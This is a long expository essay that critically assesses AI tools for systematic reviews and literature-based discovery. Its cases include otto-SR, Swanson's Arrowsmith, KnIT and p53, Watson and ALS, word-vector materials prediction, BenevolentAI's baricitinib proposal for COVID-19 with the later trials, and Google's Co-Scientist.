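A systematic review often takes more than a thousand hours and over a year, which is one reason so few questions have an up-to-date one. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao et al., 2025) describes otto-SR, a system that uses language models to do most of the job. Cao and colleagues compared it with graduate-level researchers working in pairs, using 32,357 citations from five published reviews. The system identified 96.7% of the studies that belonged in the reviews, while the human pairs identified 81.7%. The two were about equally good at rejecting studies that did not belong. When extracting data from the papers, otto-SR was right 93.1% of the time, compared with 79.7% for the humans.

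The team then used it to reproduce and update an entire issue of 12 Cochrane reviews, which meant sorting 146,276 citations. Cao says this took two days and would normally take about 12 person-years. The system identified 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Two of the reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. A revised abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* drops the two-day figure and adds that two people verified the system's output before the pooling, so the changed results came from the system and its checkers together.

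AI systems did worse in tests from 2026. Xie, Su and colleagues (2026), in *MetaSyn*, collected 422 meta-analyses from the Nature group of journals and had the systems redo 86 of them from a library of 140,585 articles. The best search put 91.7% of the right articles among its top 200, but no system listed more than 51.2% of them in its final report. The systems correctly stated whether the overall answer was positive, negative or mixed only 51–62% of the time. The main problem came after the search. Even when given only the right articles, GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, listed 48% of them.

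Part of the gap arises because several systems had to write the whole report in one go from titles and abstracts, whereas otto-SR screened studies as a separate task and also read full papers. But one system that screened article by article still rejected about half of the correct articles it had found. Screening works better in some other setups. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, which covers five reviews, two older models kept at least 90% of the eligible studies at the title-and-abstract stage and cut the reading by 62–97%.

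In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) automated every step of a meta-analysis from the search to the final statistics. They tested the system on whether AI-written messages persuade people better than human-written ones. The system included five of the seven studies in a recent human meta-analysis, plus three others, one of which was about a different question. The pooled effect was 0.143 standard deviations in favour of AI, compared with 0.020 in the human meta-analysis. Taherinezhad and colleagues count this as close agreement because the gap is within a tolerance that other researchers have used. But a reader would conclude from the automated review that AI is somewhat more persuasive, and from the human one that there is almost no difference.

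Language models may also score well partly because they remember published reviews from their training data. A team that adjusts its instructions while looking at the test answers will also get inflated scores. In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, including Cao, examined 229 studies of AI in systematic reviews, covering 440 tasks. For 99.8% of the tasks, the researchers who ran them did not report setting the test data aside before tuning the instructions.

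A fairer test would use unfinished reviews. Slides from the National Academies in 2026 outline such a test, which would randomly assign tasks in 10 to 15 Cochrane updates to conventional, partly automated or fully automated methods.

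## Programs that search the literature for missing links

Pooling results requires studies that address the question directly. Where there are none, as with fish oil and Raynaud's in 1986, a reader can only link findings from studies of other questions. Swanson found such links by trial and error, and researchers have since written many programs to search for them. The programs produce hypotheses easily, but laboratories have rarely tested them.

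### How the programs find links

Swanson and Smalheiser's program, Arrowsmith, starts from two topics, such as magnesium and migraine. It collects the titles of papers on each and lists the words and phrases that appear in both sets. It then deletes words that are too general to be useful, using a list that had nearly 9,500 entries by 2006, and ranks the rest. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* describes a later ranking method that combines seven features of each term, including how frequent, recent and specific it is. The user reads the titles that contain the top terms and decides whether together they support a link between the two topics.

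A shared word shows that two topics have something in common, but not how they are related. Swanson argued that people with Raynaud's have thick blood and that fish oil thins it. Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač (2025) accidentally reverse both facts when they retell his argument in *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery*. A program that only counts shared words would find the same link in either version. It would also find the link if fish oil thickened the blood and made the disease worse.

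Some programs extract the relations that sentences state between concepts. One of them, SemRep, turns a sentence into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "fish oil – reduces – blood viscosity". A program can then search for a pattern, such as a disease that raises something and a substance that lowers it, and ignore sentences that deny a relation. Millions of these statements form a knowledge graph, a database of entities, such as drugs and proteins, linked by stated relations. SemRep sometimes misreads sentences, and it recognises only the concepts in its medical vocabulary.

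Link prediction treats the literature as a network in which each concept is a point and each published association is a line. The program gives every missing line a score. The simplest score counts shared neighbours. Suppose a disease has 50 neighbours, and a little-studied substance has 40 and shares 10 of them with the disease. Aspirin, which appears in papers on almost everything, has 1,000 neighbours and shares 20, so it scores higher on the simple count. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared neighbours by the total number of distinct neighbours, which gives 10/80, or 0.125, for the little-studied substance and 20/1,030, or 0.019, for aspirin. The choice of formula therefore determines whether famous or obscure substances rank higher. More recent programs use neural networks that learn from known links how to score paths between concepts.

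A program that uses word vectors doesn't need a list of relations. It represents each word by a list of numbers (200 in the materials study described below) and adjusts the numbers until it can use them to predict nearby words well. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. A material's name can therefore have numbers similar to those of "thermoelectric" even if no abstract contains both, because the two appear near many of the same words. This is like an ABC search that uses thousands of B terms at once and gives each a weight.

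### Why the candidates multiply

In the invented example below, an open search starts from one disease. Papers associate the disease with 400 terms, and each of those terms with 300 others, which makes 120,000 paths.

| Filter | What remains |
|---|---|
| None | 400 intermediate terms, 120,000 paths |
| Delete general words, such as "patient" | 200 intermediate terms, 60,000 paths |
| Keep only terms for processes in the body | 60 intermediate terms, 18,000 paths |
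| Keep only paths that end in a drug or a food | 1,800 paths |
| Merge synonyms and paths to the same substance | 600 substances |
| Remove substances already mentioned with the disease | 450 substances |
| Require at least five different intermediate terms | 45 substances |

The number of paths grows fast because each step multiplies it. A second intermediate term would multiply the original 120,000 paths by another 300, to 36 million.

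Each filter can also delete the right answer. If the filter in the fourth row had kept only drugs, a search on Raynaud's might have lost fish oil. The last filter would remove arginine from a search on somatomedin C if growth hormone were the only link between them. Choosing the filters takes knowledge of the subject, so a program's results partly reflect the judgement of the person who sets it up.

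### How developers score the programs

The most common test by far is whether a program can rediscover one of Swanson's links, usually fish oil or magnesium, from papers published before Swanson's. The developers know the answer in advance and can adjust the filters until it appears near the top of the results. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* gives Arrowsmith itself as an example of the problem, because it reproduced some of the medical discoveries but failed to find the links between arginine and somatomedin C. Other researchers made the test even easier by giving their program only the 65 articles that Swanson's fish oil paper cites, so Swanson had already selected the papers it had to connect.

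Time-slicing is harder to rig because developers can run it on many starting topics without knowing the answers; one team used 100. However, it counts mentions rather than confirmed links, so it can reward a program for picking popular substances, which will soon appear in papers with many diseases whether or not they treat them. It also counts a correct hypothesis as a failure if nobody has studied it yet.

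The summary statistics can also make a program look more useful than it is. Suppose a program ranks 100,000 pairs, later papers mention 100 of them, and 90 of those are in the program's top 10,000. Developers often report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and this program would score about 0.9. Its lift is also good, at 9, because successes are nine times as common in the top 10,000 as among all the pairs. But its precision, the share of listed candidates that succeed, is only 0.9%, so someone who worked through the top 10,000 would find 9,910 failures.

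Precision depends on how far down a program's list one counts and how many true links there are to find, and developers have no agreed set of test problems, so no single figure is typical of the field. The most informative figures come from a few studies that tested particular lists in the laboratory or checked them against later literature.

### Kinases that act on p53

The protein p53 helps prevent cancer by stopping damaged cells from multiplying. Kinases are proteins that attach phosphate groups to other proteins, which can switch those proteins on or off. Humans have over 500 kinases, and by 2014 biologists knew of 33 that attach phosphate groups to p53. Scott Spangler of IBM, Olivier Lichtarge of Baylor College of Medicine and their colleagues built a program called KnIT to look for more, and described it in *Automated hypothesis generation based on mining scientific literature* (2014).

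Medical Xpress' *Study shows promise in automated reasoning, hypothesis generation over complete medical literature* (2014) describes the first test of KnIT, which was retrospective. The program used papers published up to 2003 to identify 74 kinases. Biologists already knew that ten of these act on p53, and KnIT ranked the other 64. Later work showed that nine of the 64 act on p53, and KnIT had predicted seven of them. This is better evidence than a count of mentions, because biologists had established the links. However, the result is only impressive if KnIT's list of predictions was short. If it had named 32 of the 64, for example, picking 32 at random would have found four or five of the nine.

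The group then made predictions that nobody had tested. Choi, Dayaram and colleagues (2018), in *Literature-based automated discovery of tumor suppressor p53 phosphorylation and inhibition by NEK2*, started from 21 million abstracts and compared the words used about each of 259 kinases. They linked similar kinases in a network and ranked them by spreading a score through it from the kinases already known to act on p53. They tested 26 commercially available kinases from the top and bottom of the ranking. In a test tube, 9 of the 26 attached phosphate to p53, and in human cells, 12 bound to it. Six did both and 11 did neither.

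The six came mostly from the top of the ranking, a pattern that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.005). But the 26 deliberately included kinases that KnIT predicted would fail, so 6 in 26, or 23%, is not its hit rate. Choi and colleagues say that the two tests do not settle whether a kinase acts on p53, so five of the six are only likely discoveries. They confirmed the other, NEK2, by showing that it attaches phosphate to a particular site on p53 in living cells and makes p53 less effective. When they gave p53 to cells that lacked it, about 14% of the cells showed signs of self-destruction, compared with 2% when they added NEK2 as well.

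p53 may be an unusually easy subject because biologists have written tens of thousands of papers on it. When Choi and colleagues ran time-sliced tests on three other proteins, the AUC was only 0.65 to 0.68.

### Proteins altered in ALS

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles and is usually fatal within five years. Some inherited cases come from mutations in proteins that bind RNA, the molecule that carries instructions from genes. In *Artificial intelligence in neurodegenerative disease research* (2017), Bakkar, Kovalik and colleagues used IBM's Watson and a method similar to Choi's to look for other RNA-binding proteins involved in ALS.

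In a time-sliced test, researchers gave Watson abstracts published up to the end of 2012 and eight proteins then known to carry ALS mutations. Geneticists reported ALS mutations in four more proteins between 2013 and 2017. Watson ranked these four 1st, 50th, 89th and 165th out of more than 1,400 candidates. Its top ten also included a protein that other researchers linked to ALS in 2014, so the precision of the top ten was 2 in 10.

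For the new predictions, Watson ranked 1,478 proteins by their similarity to 11 already linked to ALS. Bakkar and colleagues compared tissue from people who had died with ALS to tissue from people without neurological disease, and counted a protein as confirmed if it differed significantly in more than one kind of test. They left out two of the top ten because earlier studies had already linked them to ALS, and confirmed five of the other eight (63%). The paper's headline figure of eight in ten also counts the two they left out and one of the three they did not confirm, which had an earlier link to the disease.

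Three of those five had been in the top ten of the time-sliced test, where they counted as failures because nobody had yet reported a link. Counting them as successes raises the precision of that list from 2 in 10 to 5 in 10.

The lift is much less certain. Bakkar and colleagues tested three proteins from the bottom of the ranking and found no changes, but these do a different job in the cell from most known ALS proteins, so they were an unusually weak comparison. Randomly chosen RNA-binding proteins would have been a fairer one. If 20% of such proteins would pass, which Bakkar and colleagues consider a cautious assumption, the chance of at least five passes in eight is about 1%. If half would pass, it is 36%. Half is not absurd, because each protein had several chances to pass and the changes did not have to be consistent. For example, one of the five that passed looked more abundant in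 stained ALS tissue but less abundant when the team measured it in spinal cord extracts.

A protein counts as confirmed here if it differs in people with ALS, so it may contribute to the disease or result from it. Some of the evidence was also already in print. Four of the eight proteins appear in the supplementary tables of earlier studies, among hundreds of proteins that might interact with known ALS proteins. Watson had only abstracts, so it could not use those tables.

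### Thermoelectric materials

Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, collected 3.3 million abstracts and trained word vectors on the 1.5 million about inorganic materials, which gave better results than using them all. They then ranked compounds by how close their vectors were to the vector for "thermoelectric". A compound of caesium, silver, gallium and selenium came third among those that no abstract had described as thermoelectric. Its vector was close to those of "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "optoelectronic", words that often appear near good thermoelectrics.

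The team compared the ranking with physical calculations of the power factor, which is one part of a thermoelectric's performance. The 7,663 materials that no abstract had linked to thermoelectrics averaged 11.5 microwatts per centimetre per kelvin squared. The program's ten highest-ranked materials averaged 40.8, well above the 17.0 for known thermoelectrics. This is stronger evidence than later mentions because the calculations did not depend on what researchers chose to study, although the power factors were calculated rather than measured.

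For the time-sliced test, Tshitoyan and colleagues trained separate word vectors for each year from 2001 to 2018 and followed each year's top 50 predictions. The predicted materials were eight times as likely to be studied later as randomly chosen unstudied materials, and three times as likely as materials with a non-zero band gap.

Three of the top five predictions of 2009 later appeared in papers. Researchers reported a copper, gallium and tellurium compound in 2012, and it is now among the best thermoelectrics known. Rhenium disulfide and a cadmium compound appeared eight or nine years after the prediction. Nobody had studied the other two, which contain toxic or expensive elements. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* states that all three reported materials had their properties "positively measured", but Tshitoyan and colleagues write only that papers had suggested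 the later two would be good thermoelectrics. On the evidence they give, the list contained one clear success and two materials that others also considered promising.

As another measure of precision, a manual search found that 48 (32%) of the first 150 predictions from the full collection had already been studied as thermoelectrics in papers outside it. The program had no access to those papers, so it had correctly identified materials that researchers considered worth studying. But a user looking for new ideas would have had to search the literature for each prediction to rule these out.

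*How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* objects that word vectors repackage an old idea. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg proved that the method approximately compresses a table of pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words appear together than they would by chance. If one word appears in 1% of passages and another in 0.5%, they would appear together in 0.005% by chance. If they appear together in 0.02%, the ratio is 4, and the table records the logarithm of 4. For a vocabulary of 500,000 words, the table has 250 billion cells, which the vectors compress into 100 million numbers. Gordon and Dumais had proposed a similar compression for literature-based discovery in 1998.

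The objection is right about where the information comes from, but the predictions can still be useful. Compressing the counts gives a score even to pairs of words that have never appeared together, and the resulting ranking can save a chemist time. The more serious problem is that an abstract reporting that a material is a poor thermoelectric still puts the material's name and "thermoelectric" together. Tshitoyan and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect it to matter less in abstracts, which mostly report positive results, than in full papers.

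### What language models have added

Developers first used language models to improve the older programs. In a search for COVID-19 drugs, for example, Kastrin and colleagues used a small model called BERT to select accurate relations before building a knowledge graph. Larger models can also work with text outside the medical databases, so literature-based discovery no longer depends on those databases' fixed vocabularies. Other researchers have found that most published hypotheses in the social sciences would fit the same approach.

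More importantly, a language model can state a hypothesis in full. For the link between arginine and somatomedin C, it can specify the dose, the type of patient, and whether people should swallow the arginine or receive it by infusion. The link alone doesn't distinguish swallowing from infusion, which was the weak point of Swanson's argument. SciMON, one of the systems in the survey by Kastrin and colleagues, writes an idea, compares it with published work and revises it until it is different enough. Its developers found its ideas more original than those of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Originality is easy to check against the literature, but it is no evidence that an idea is correct.

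By 2024, developers had begun to use language models for the whole process of reading papers, proposing hypotheses and criticising them. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* argues that such models have the same limit as word vectors, because they too learn from which words occur together. This objection is much less convincing for language models than for word vectors, because a language model can detect things that word counts don't show, such as an experiment that used the wrong dose or two findings that point in opposite directions. The essay's warning about errors is stronger, because an expert can easily dismiss a wrong link in a ranked list but may need hours to refute a fluent argument for a wrong hypothesis. Time-slicing is also harder to trust with these models, since their training data may include the later papers.

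### Why few scientists used the programs

The older programs were awkward to use. Most produced a ranked list without explaining how the entries related to the starting topic, so the user had to look up the papers behind each item. Developers seldom studied how scientists used the programs. When Cohen and colleagues tested EpiphaNet, they observed one expert and one undergraduate for about six and a half hours in total.

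Smalheiser gives a more basic reason, which is that researchers generally have more hypotheses than they have time to test. They also know why they find their own ideas promising. A program's suggestion has to be better than the experiment it would displace, which is a much higher standard than beating a random candidate.

Suppose a laboratory can test eight ideas a year and 10% of its own ideas work, so it averages 0.8 discoveries a year. A program that adds a thousand ideas of the same quality doesn't raise that average, because the laboratory can still test only eight. If the laboratory instead tests a program's top eight suggestions each year, and those have a hit rate of 30%, the average rises to 2.4. That triples its progress, provided the discoveries are equally valuable.

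Smalheiser's point applies less where candidates are easy to test. Tshitoyan and colleagues could compare their ranking with calculations for thousands of materials, and a longer list of candidates is useful there because a computer can do the first round of testing. For a disease like ALS, testing each candidate takes weeks of work on scarce human tissue, and testing a drug requires a clinical trial.

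## Baricitinib for COVID-19

The literature-derived hypothesis that has gone furthest in clinical trials is that baricitinib, a pill for rheumatoid arthritis, could treat COVID-19. Staff of the London drug discovery company BenevolentAI proposed it in early February 2020, before the disease had that name, in a letter to *The Lancet*, Richardson and colleagues (2020), *Baricitinib as potential treatment for 2019-nCoV acute respiratory disease*. Large trials later showed that baricitinib reduces deaths, though probably not for the reason the letter emphasized.

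### How the search worked

BenevolentAI already had a knowledge graph of drugs, proteins and diseases, compiled from dozens of databases and from papers that its software had processed. According to *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19* (Smith, Oechsle and colleagues, 2021), nearly 20% of the relations came from the literature alone. In January 2020 the graph contained little about the new virus, so the software added about 40,000 relations from recent papers on coronaviruses. The staff then searched the graph for the human proteins most closely associated with the virus and found 556.

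The software arranged these proteins in a network and sorted them into clusters. To narrow the network, the staff searched the literature for proteins often mentioned alongside viral entry and kept 250 that were also in the network. One small cluster included AAK1, a protein that helps regulate endocytosis, the process by which cells engulf material from outside. Many viruses enter cells this way. The staff guessed that the new virus did too, and that a drug blocking AAK1 might keep it out.

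They then added 198 proteins from papers on viral endocytosis and 209 from papers on inflammation, which causes much of the lung damage in severe COVID-19. Finally, they searched for approved drugs that act on both the endocytosis cluster and a cluster of proteins involved in signalling by cytokines, the chemical messengers that drive inflammation.

The query returned 16 drugs. Nine bound too weakly to AAK1 and related enzymes to block them at normal doses. The staff compared the other seven by how much of each drug circulates freely in the blood and how much potency it loses inside cells. Sunitinib, a cancer drug, binds AAK1 slightly more strongly than baricitinib, but too little of it circulates to suppress inflammation. Baricitinib seemed able to both block AAK1 and suppress inflammation. The whole search took 48 hours.

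People therefore made most of the important choices. They decided to look for both effects, picked out the endocytosis cluster and judged which doses were realistic. Smith and colleagues report that endocytosis proteins are heavily over-represented in the final network, but this is weak evidence for the hypothesis because the staff had added many of those proteins themselves.

Published laboratory studies had already shown that the cancer drugs sunitinib and erlotinib reduce infection by several viruses, including dengue and Ebola, and the graph contained published measurements of how strongly baricitinib binds AAK1. BenevolentAI connected these findings to the new virus and compared doses.

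The company's accounts of the search don't quite match. The first letter, by Richardson and colleagues, describes a search for drugs that block infection. It found 378 AAK1 inhibitors, of which 47 were approved drugs and six had a high affinity for AAK1. A search for drugs that both block infection and reduce inflammation first appears three weeks later in a second letter, Stebbing, Phelan and colleagues (2020), *COVID-19*, as a way to take the work further. Smith and colleagues describe a single search in January. The first letter did suggest that baricitinib might reduce "both the viral entry and the inflammation", as quoted by the limbic, a medical news site. But the letter suggests that the anti-inflammatory effect was at first an extra advantage of a drug chosen to block infection.

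### Why some doctors objected

Baricitinib suppresses the immune system, so it seemed a strange drug to give someone with a severe infection. It blocks JAK1 and JAK2, two enzymes that relay the signals of several cytokines. The same enzymes also relay the signals of interferon, which helps cells resist viruses. ContagionLive reported that rheumatologists in Lombardy, then the centre of Europe's first major outbreak, objected that the drug might therefore make the infection worse.

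BenevolentAI's reply also came from the literature. Smith and colleagues point out that interferon had given inconsistent results as an antiviral treatment. In the 2003 SARS epidemic, patients who died showed strong interferon activity, while severely ill patients who recovered showed little. The sickest patients may simply have produced more interferon, so this doesn't prove it was harmful. As with indomethacin and Alzheimer's disease, published findings supported two opposite predictions, and only a trial could show which was right.

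### The trials

Early studies in Italy and Spain were encouraging, but they were small and did not assign patients at random. Three large randomized trials followed.

| Trial | Patients | Baricitinib added to | Main result | Deaths within 28 days, with and without baricitinib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 | 1,033 | Remdesivir, an antiviral | Median recovery in 7 days instead of 8 | 5.1% and 7.8% |
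| COV-BARRIER | 1,525 | Usual care | No significant difference in progression to ventilation or death | 8.1% and 13.1% |
| RECOVERY | 8,156 | Usual care | Significantly fewer deaths | 12.4% and 13.6% |

In ACTT-2, the benefit was largest among patients on high-flow oxygen or non-invasive ventilation, whose median recovery time fell from 18 days to 10. Smith and colleagues say that the trial "proved" the drug's efficacy and cite a 35% reduction in deaths. ACTT-2 did show faster recovery, but the confidence interval for the effect on deaths runs from a 61% decrease to a 9% increase, so the trial did not establish whether baricitinib reduces deaths.

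COV-BARRIER, a trial sponsored by the drug's manufacturer, Eli Lilly, missed its main goal but recorded 38% fewer deaths among patients given baricitinib. A secondary result in a trial that misses its main goal needs confirmation, and RECOVERY, a British trial with more than five times as many patients, provided it. *Baricitinib in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* (Abani, Abbas and colleagues, 2022) found a 13% reduction in the death rate after adjusting for age, with a confidence interval from 1% to 23%. At the death rate in the usual-care group, this means roughly 17 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The patients were already getting good treatment, with 95% on corticosteroids such as dexamethasone.

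Abani and colleagues also pooled all nine completed trials of drugs that block JAK enzymes. The eight earlier trials suggested a 43% reduction in deaths, and adding RECOVERY cut the estimate to 20%. The small trials had exaggerated the benefit, as small trials of magnesium for heart attacks had, but this time a real effect remained. Not every trial found a benefit. *Efficacy and safety of baricitinib in hospitalized adults* reports that in Bari-SolidAct, a trial in severe and critical patients, 15.1% of patients on baricitinib and 15.4% of those on placebo died within 60 days.

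The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized baricitinib with remdesivir for emergency use in November 2020, based on ACTT-2 and before most of these results were available. It dropped the requirement for remdesivir in July 2021. The World Health Organization strongly recommended the drug for severe COVID-19 in January 2022, and the FDA fully approved it in May 2022 for hospitalized adults who need oxygen or ventilation. Baricitinib has therefore reached the two highest levels of confirmation, a controlled trial and adoption in practice.

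### Which mechanism explains the benefit

The trials confirm that baricitinib works, but perhaps not for the reason that led BenevolentAI to propose it. Doctors already knew that baricitinib reduces inflammation, which is why it helps people with arthritis. The new part of BenevolentAI's hypothesis was that the drug would also keep the virus out of cells.

Comparing baricitinib with related drugs helps to separate the two explanations. Stebbing and colleagues estimated that ruxolitinib, another JAK inhibitor, would need to reach 700 nanomolar to block half of the AAK1 inside cells, but only 117 nanomolar circulates freely in patients. A third JAK inhibitor, tofacitinib, has no detectable effect on AAK1. The researchers concluded that baricitinib was "a special case among the approved drugs". If its effect on AAK1 matters much, baricitinib should save more lives than the other two.

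The trials show no sign of this. One of the ruxolitinib trials also found significantly fewer deaths. The pooled reduction in deaths is 20% for all the JAK inhibitors and 19% for baricitinib alone. The trials of ruxolitinib and tofacitinib were too small to rule out a modest advantage for baricitinib, but the simplest explanation is that all three drugs help by reducing inflammation. Tocilizumab, which blocks the cytokine interleukin-6, also reduces deaths from COVID-19.

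Laboratory results on baricitinib's antiviral effect are mixed. *Mechanism of baricitinib supports artificial intelligence-predicted testing in COVID-19 patients* confirmed that the drug binds strongly to AAK1 and reduces infection in small clusters of human liver cells. However, the review *Two Years into the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that baricitinib did not stop the virus from multiplying in two other standard cell lines, one derived from human lung. In infected rhesus monkeys, baricitinib reduced inflammation and lung damage but did not lower the amount of virus in the nose, throat or lungs.

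The dose may be part of the problem. Stebbing and colleagues estimated that 34 nM of baricitinib would block half of the AAK1 inside cells, and compared this with a peak of 103 nM in the blood at 10 milligrams a day. The large trials used 4 milligrams. If the concentration falls in proportion to the dose, the peak is about 41 nM, enough to block slightly more than half of the AAK1 for a short time each day. Smith and colleagues use a higher peak of 68 nM, which would block about two-thirds.

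Smith and colleagues still see a hint of an antiviral effect in the trials. Baricitinib reduced deaths in COV-BARRIER, even though most patients were already on corticosteroids, but it did no better than dexamethasone in a later trial, ACTT-4, where all patients received remdesivir. Smith and colleagues suggest that baricitinib's antiviral effect was useful in COV-BARRIER but redundant in ACTT-4, because remdesivir was already acting against the virus. But ACTT-4 compared baricitinib with a steroid, while COV-BARRIER added it to one, so both results are what one would expect of two anti-inflammatory drugs that are about equally good and work better together. RECOVERY is also evidence against the suggestion, because it found no sign that baricitinib helped patients on remdesivir less than others.

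BenevolentAI was therefore right about the drug, while the most original part of its reasoning remains unproven and probably contributes little to the benefit.

### Whether doctors would have tested it anyway

Swanson probably had little influence on the trial of fish oil for Raynaud's. BenevolentAI more likely influenced the testing of baricitinib, because the ACTT-2 investigators cited its prediction in explaining why they chose the drug. They began enrolling patients on 8 May 2020, about three months after the first letter and more than a month before RECOVERY announced that dexamethasone saves lives. Until that announcement, many doctors were reluctant to suppress the immune systems of patients with COVID-19.

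Baricitinib would probably have been tested for COVID-19 eventually, even without the prediction. Another team published a randomized trial of ruxolitinib in 2020, so doctors were already interested in JAK inhibitors. Geneticists then linked severe COVID-19 to high activity of TYK2, a related enzyme that baricitinib also blocks to some extent. The RECOVERY trial (2021) cited that genetic study, the drug's effect on cytokines and the results of ACTT-2 as its reasons for testing baricitinib. The prediction most likely brought baricitinib into trials some months earlier and helped it to be chosen over similar drugs. *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing* (2026) likewise describes AI as having helped researchers form the hypothesis faster. A few months mattered a lot in 2020, but they would matter less for a disease that doctors have treated for decades.

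### The other drugs proposed for COVID-19

Baricitinib was one of many drugs suggested for COVID-19. *Artificial Intelligence for COVID-19*, a systematic review, describes one team that used AI to select 41 drugs, another that screened 8,565 and selected 40, and a third that selected 13. The list of 41 came from a knowledge graph with an AUC of 0.85. Smith and colleagues reported in 2021 that the steroids on that list had worked and hydroxychloroquine generally had not. They knew of no randomized trials of the other drugs in COVID-19, so the hit rate of the whole list is unknown. The steroids' success is weak evidence for the value of the knowledge graph, because doctors could have thought of steroids without it.

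Many prominent candidates failed. The FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine for emergency use in March 2020 based on laboratory tests, and withdrew the authorization in June. Large trials found that the drug did not reduce deaths and had harmful side effects, as *Elements of Viral Outbreak Preparedness* (2025) recounts. The HIV drugs lopinavir and ritonavir also failed, though the letter that proposed baricitinib opens by naming them among the compounds that molecular modelling suggested were likely to be effective. *Lessons Learnt from COVID-19* (2023) calls the effort to repurpose drugs for the disease "largely unsuccessful".

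No one seems to have calculated an overall hit rate, but the RECOVERY trial gives a rough one for drugs that reached a large trial. By mid-2022 it had reported on eight treatments developed for other diseases. Dexamethasone, tocilizumab and baricitinib reduced deaths. Hydroxychloroquine, lopinavir with ritonavir, azithromycin, colchicine and aspirin did not. Three in eight is far better than randomly chosen drugs would do, because the trial's leaders picked candidates that already had some support. At that rate, it is not very surprising that BenevolentAI's one recommendation succeeded. The success is more impressive given how little anyone knew about the disease in January 2020, but a single success is compatible with a true hit rate from about 3% to 100%.

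Looking back, we also single out the prediction that succeeded. If 50 groups had each recommended one drug, and each drug had an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one group would be right is about 92%. A successful group's method would look much better than it was.

### BenevolentAI's later record

If BenevolentAI's method is good at finding drugs, it should succeed more than once. The most advanced drug the company developed itself was BEN-2293, an eczema treatment applied to the skin. In April 2023, the company reported that the drug was safe in a mid-stage trial but relieved itching and inflammation no better than a placebo.

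Most new drugs fail at that stage, so one more failure is weak evidence against the method. The eczema project was also harder than finding a use for baricitinib, because it required a new molecule as well as a correct idea about which proteins to block. Baricitinib was already an approved drug with a known dose and known side effects. Smith and colleagues say that the baricitinib search was not typical of how the company discovers drugs.

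Baricitinib did little for BenevolentAI's finances, because the drug belonged to Eli Lilly. When BenevolentAI arranged to join the Amsterdam stock exchange by merging with a shell company, its planned valuation was €1.5 billion, according to Citeline's *BenevolentAI Goes Public In Europe's Largest SPAC*. It listed in 2022, and its share price later collapsed. BusinessCloud reported plans for more redundancies as the founder, Kenneth Mulvany, returned to run the company. BenevolentAI left the exchange in March 2025 after merging into a private company, Osaka Holdings, which took the BenevolentAI name. The board gave the cost of the listing as a reason, according to Business Weekly's *BenevolentAI delists and merges with Osaka Holdings*.

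## Google's Co-Scientist on leukaemia, liver scarring and phages

BenevolentAI's software cut the list of candidates to 16 drugs, but its staff decided what to look for and which drug to recommend. Google's Co-Scientist automates more of that work. A researcher describes a goal in ordinary language, and a group of language models reads the relevant papers, proposes hypotheses, criticises them and returns a ranked list with suggested experiments. Google first described the system in a preprint in February 2025, and the peer-reviewed paper appeared in *Nature* on 19 May 2026, the same day as a paper on Robin, a similar system from the research organisation FutureHouse.

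### How the system works

Co-Scientist uses Gemini 2.0, a Google language model from late 2024, in several roles that Google calls agents. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes seven. A supervisor breaks the goal into steps and assigns them. The generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, and the proximity agent groups similar ones to avoid duplicates. The reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty. The ranking agent then compares hypotheses in a tournament of debates, and the evolution agent combines and revises the winners. The meta-review agent collects lessons from the debates for the next round and writes the final proposal for the researcher.

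The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. In each match the ranking agent compares two hypotheses, sometimes through a simulated debate, and picks a winner. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was unexpected. Under the usual chess formula, a hypothesis rated 1,200 has a 24% chance of beating one rated 1,400. If a match can transfer at most 32 points, the lower-rated hypothesis would gain about 24 by winning, and the favourite would gain about 8. The ratings can therefore sort a long list without a match between every pair.

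Unlike checkmate, a win here is a language model's judgement, so a high rating means that a hypothesis did well in arguments, not that it is true. Google's preprint offers some evidence that ratings track correctness, since higher-rated answers to hard science questions with known answers were right more often. It is much harder to check whether this holds for questions nobody has answered. Google DeepMind also says that most of the system's computation goes into verifying hypotheses, but this means comparing them with papers and with databases such as ChEMBL, which covers drug-like molecules, and UniProt, which covers proteins. Like the "hypothesis testing" mode in Swanson and Smalheiser's Arrowsmith, the system looks for published support for a hypothesis but does not test it experimentally.

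The *Nature* paper appeared fifteen months after the preprint, but both describe a system built on Gemini 2.0 and the same three biomedical tests. The leukaemia work now includes combinations of drugs, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Between the two publications, the teams behind the liver and phage tests published separate papers on them. Google has also started to offer the system to individual researchers. Newer models may well do better than Gemini 2.0, but the laboratory evidence comes from tests of the older model.

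### Leukaemia

Acute myeloid leukaemia is an aggressive cancer of the white blood cells. Google used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat it. Experts chose five drugs from about 30 of the top-ranked proposals to test on leukaemia cells in the laboratory, and three worked at concentrations that doctors could plausibly use in patients.

That is a hit rate of 60% in cells, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 95%. Many drugs harm leukaemia cells in a dish, so it is hard to say how impressive this is without knowing what share of comparable drugs would pass the same test. If 30% would pass, five picked at random would include three or more successes about 16% of the time. If only 5% would pass, this would happen about once in 900 tries. The experts also contributed to the result by choosing which five drugs to test.

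Choosing drug combinations is a more natural job for a program. Thirty drugs make 435 pairs, even before doses are varied, and few laboratories could test them all. A ranking that put the useful pairs near the top would save a lot of work, even if most of its suggestions failed.

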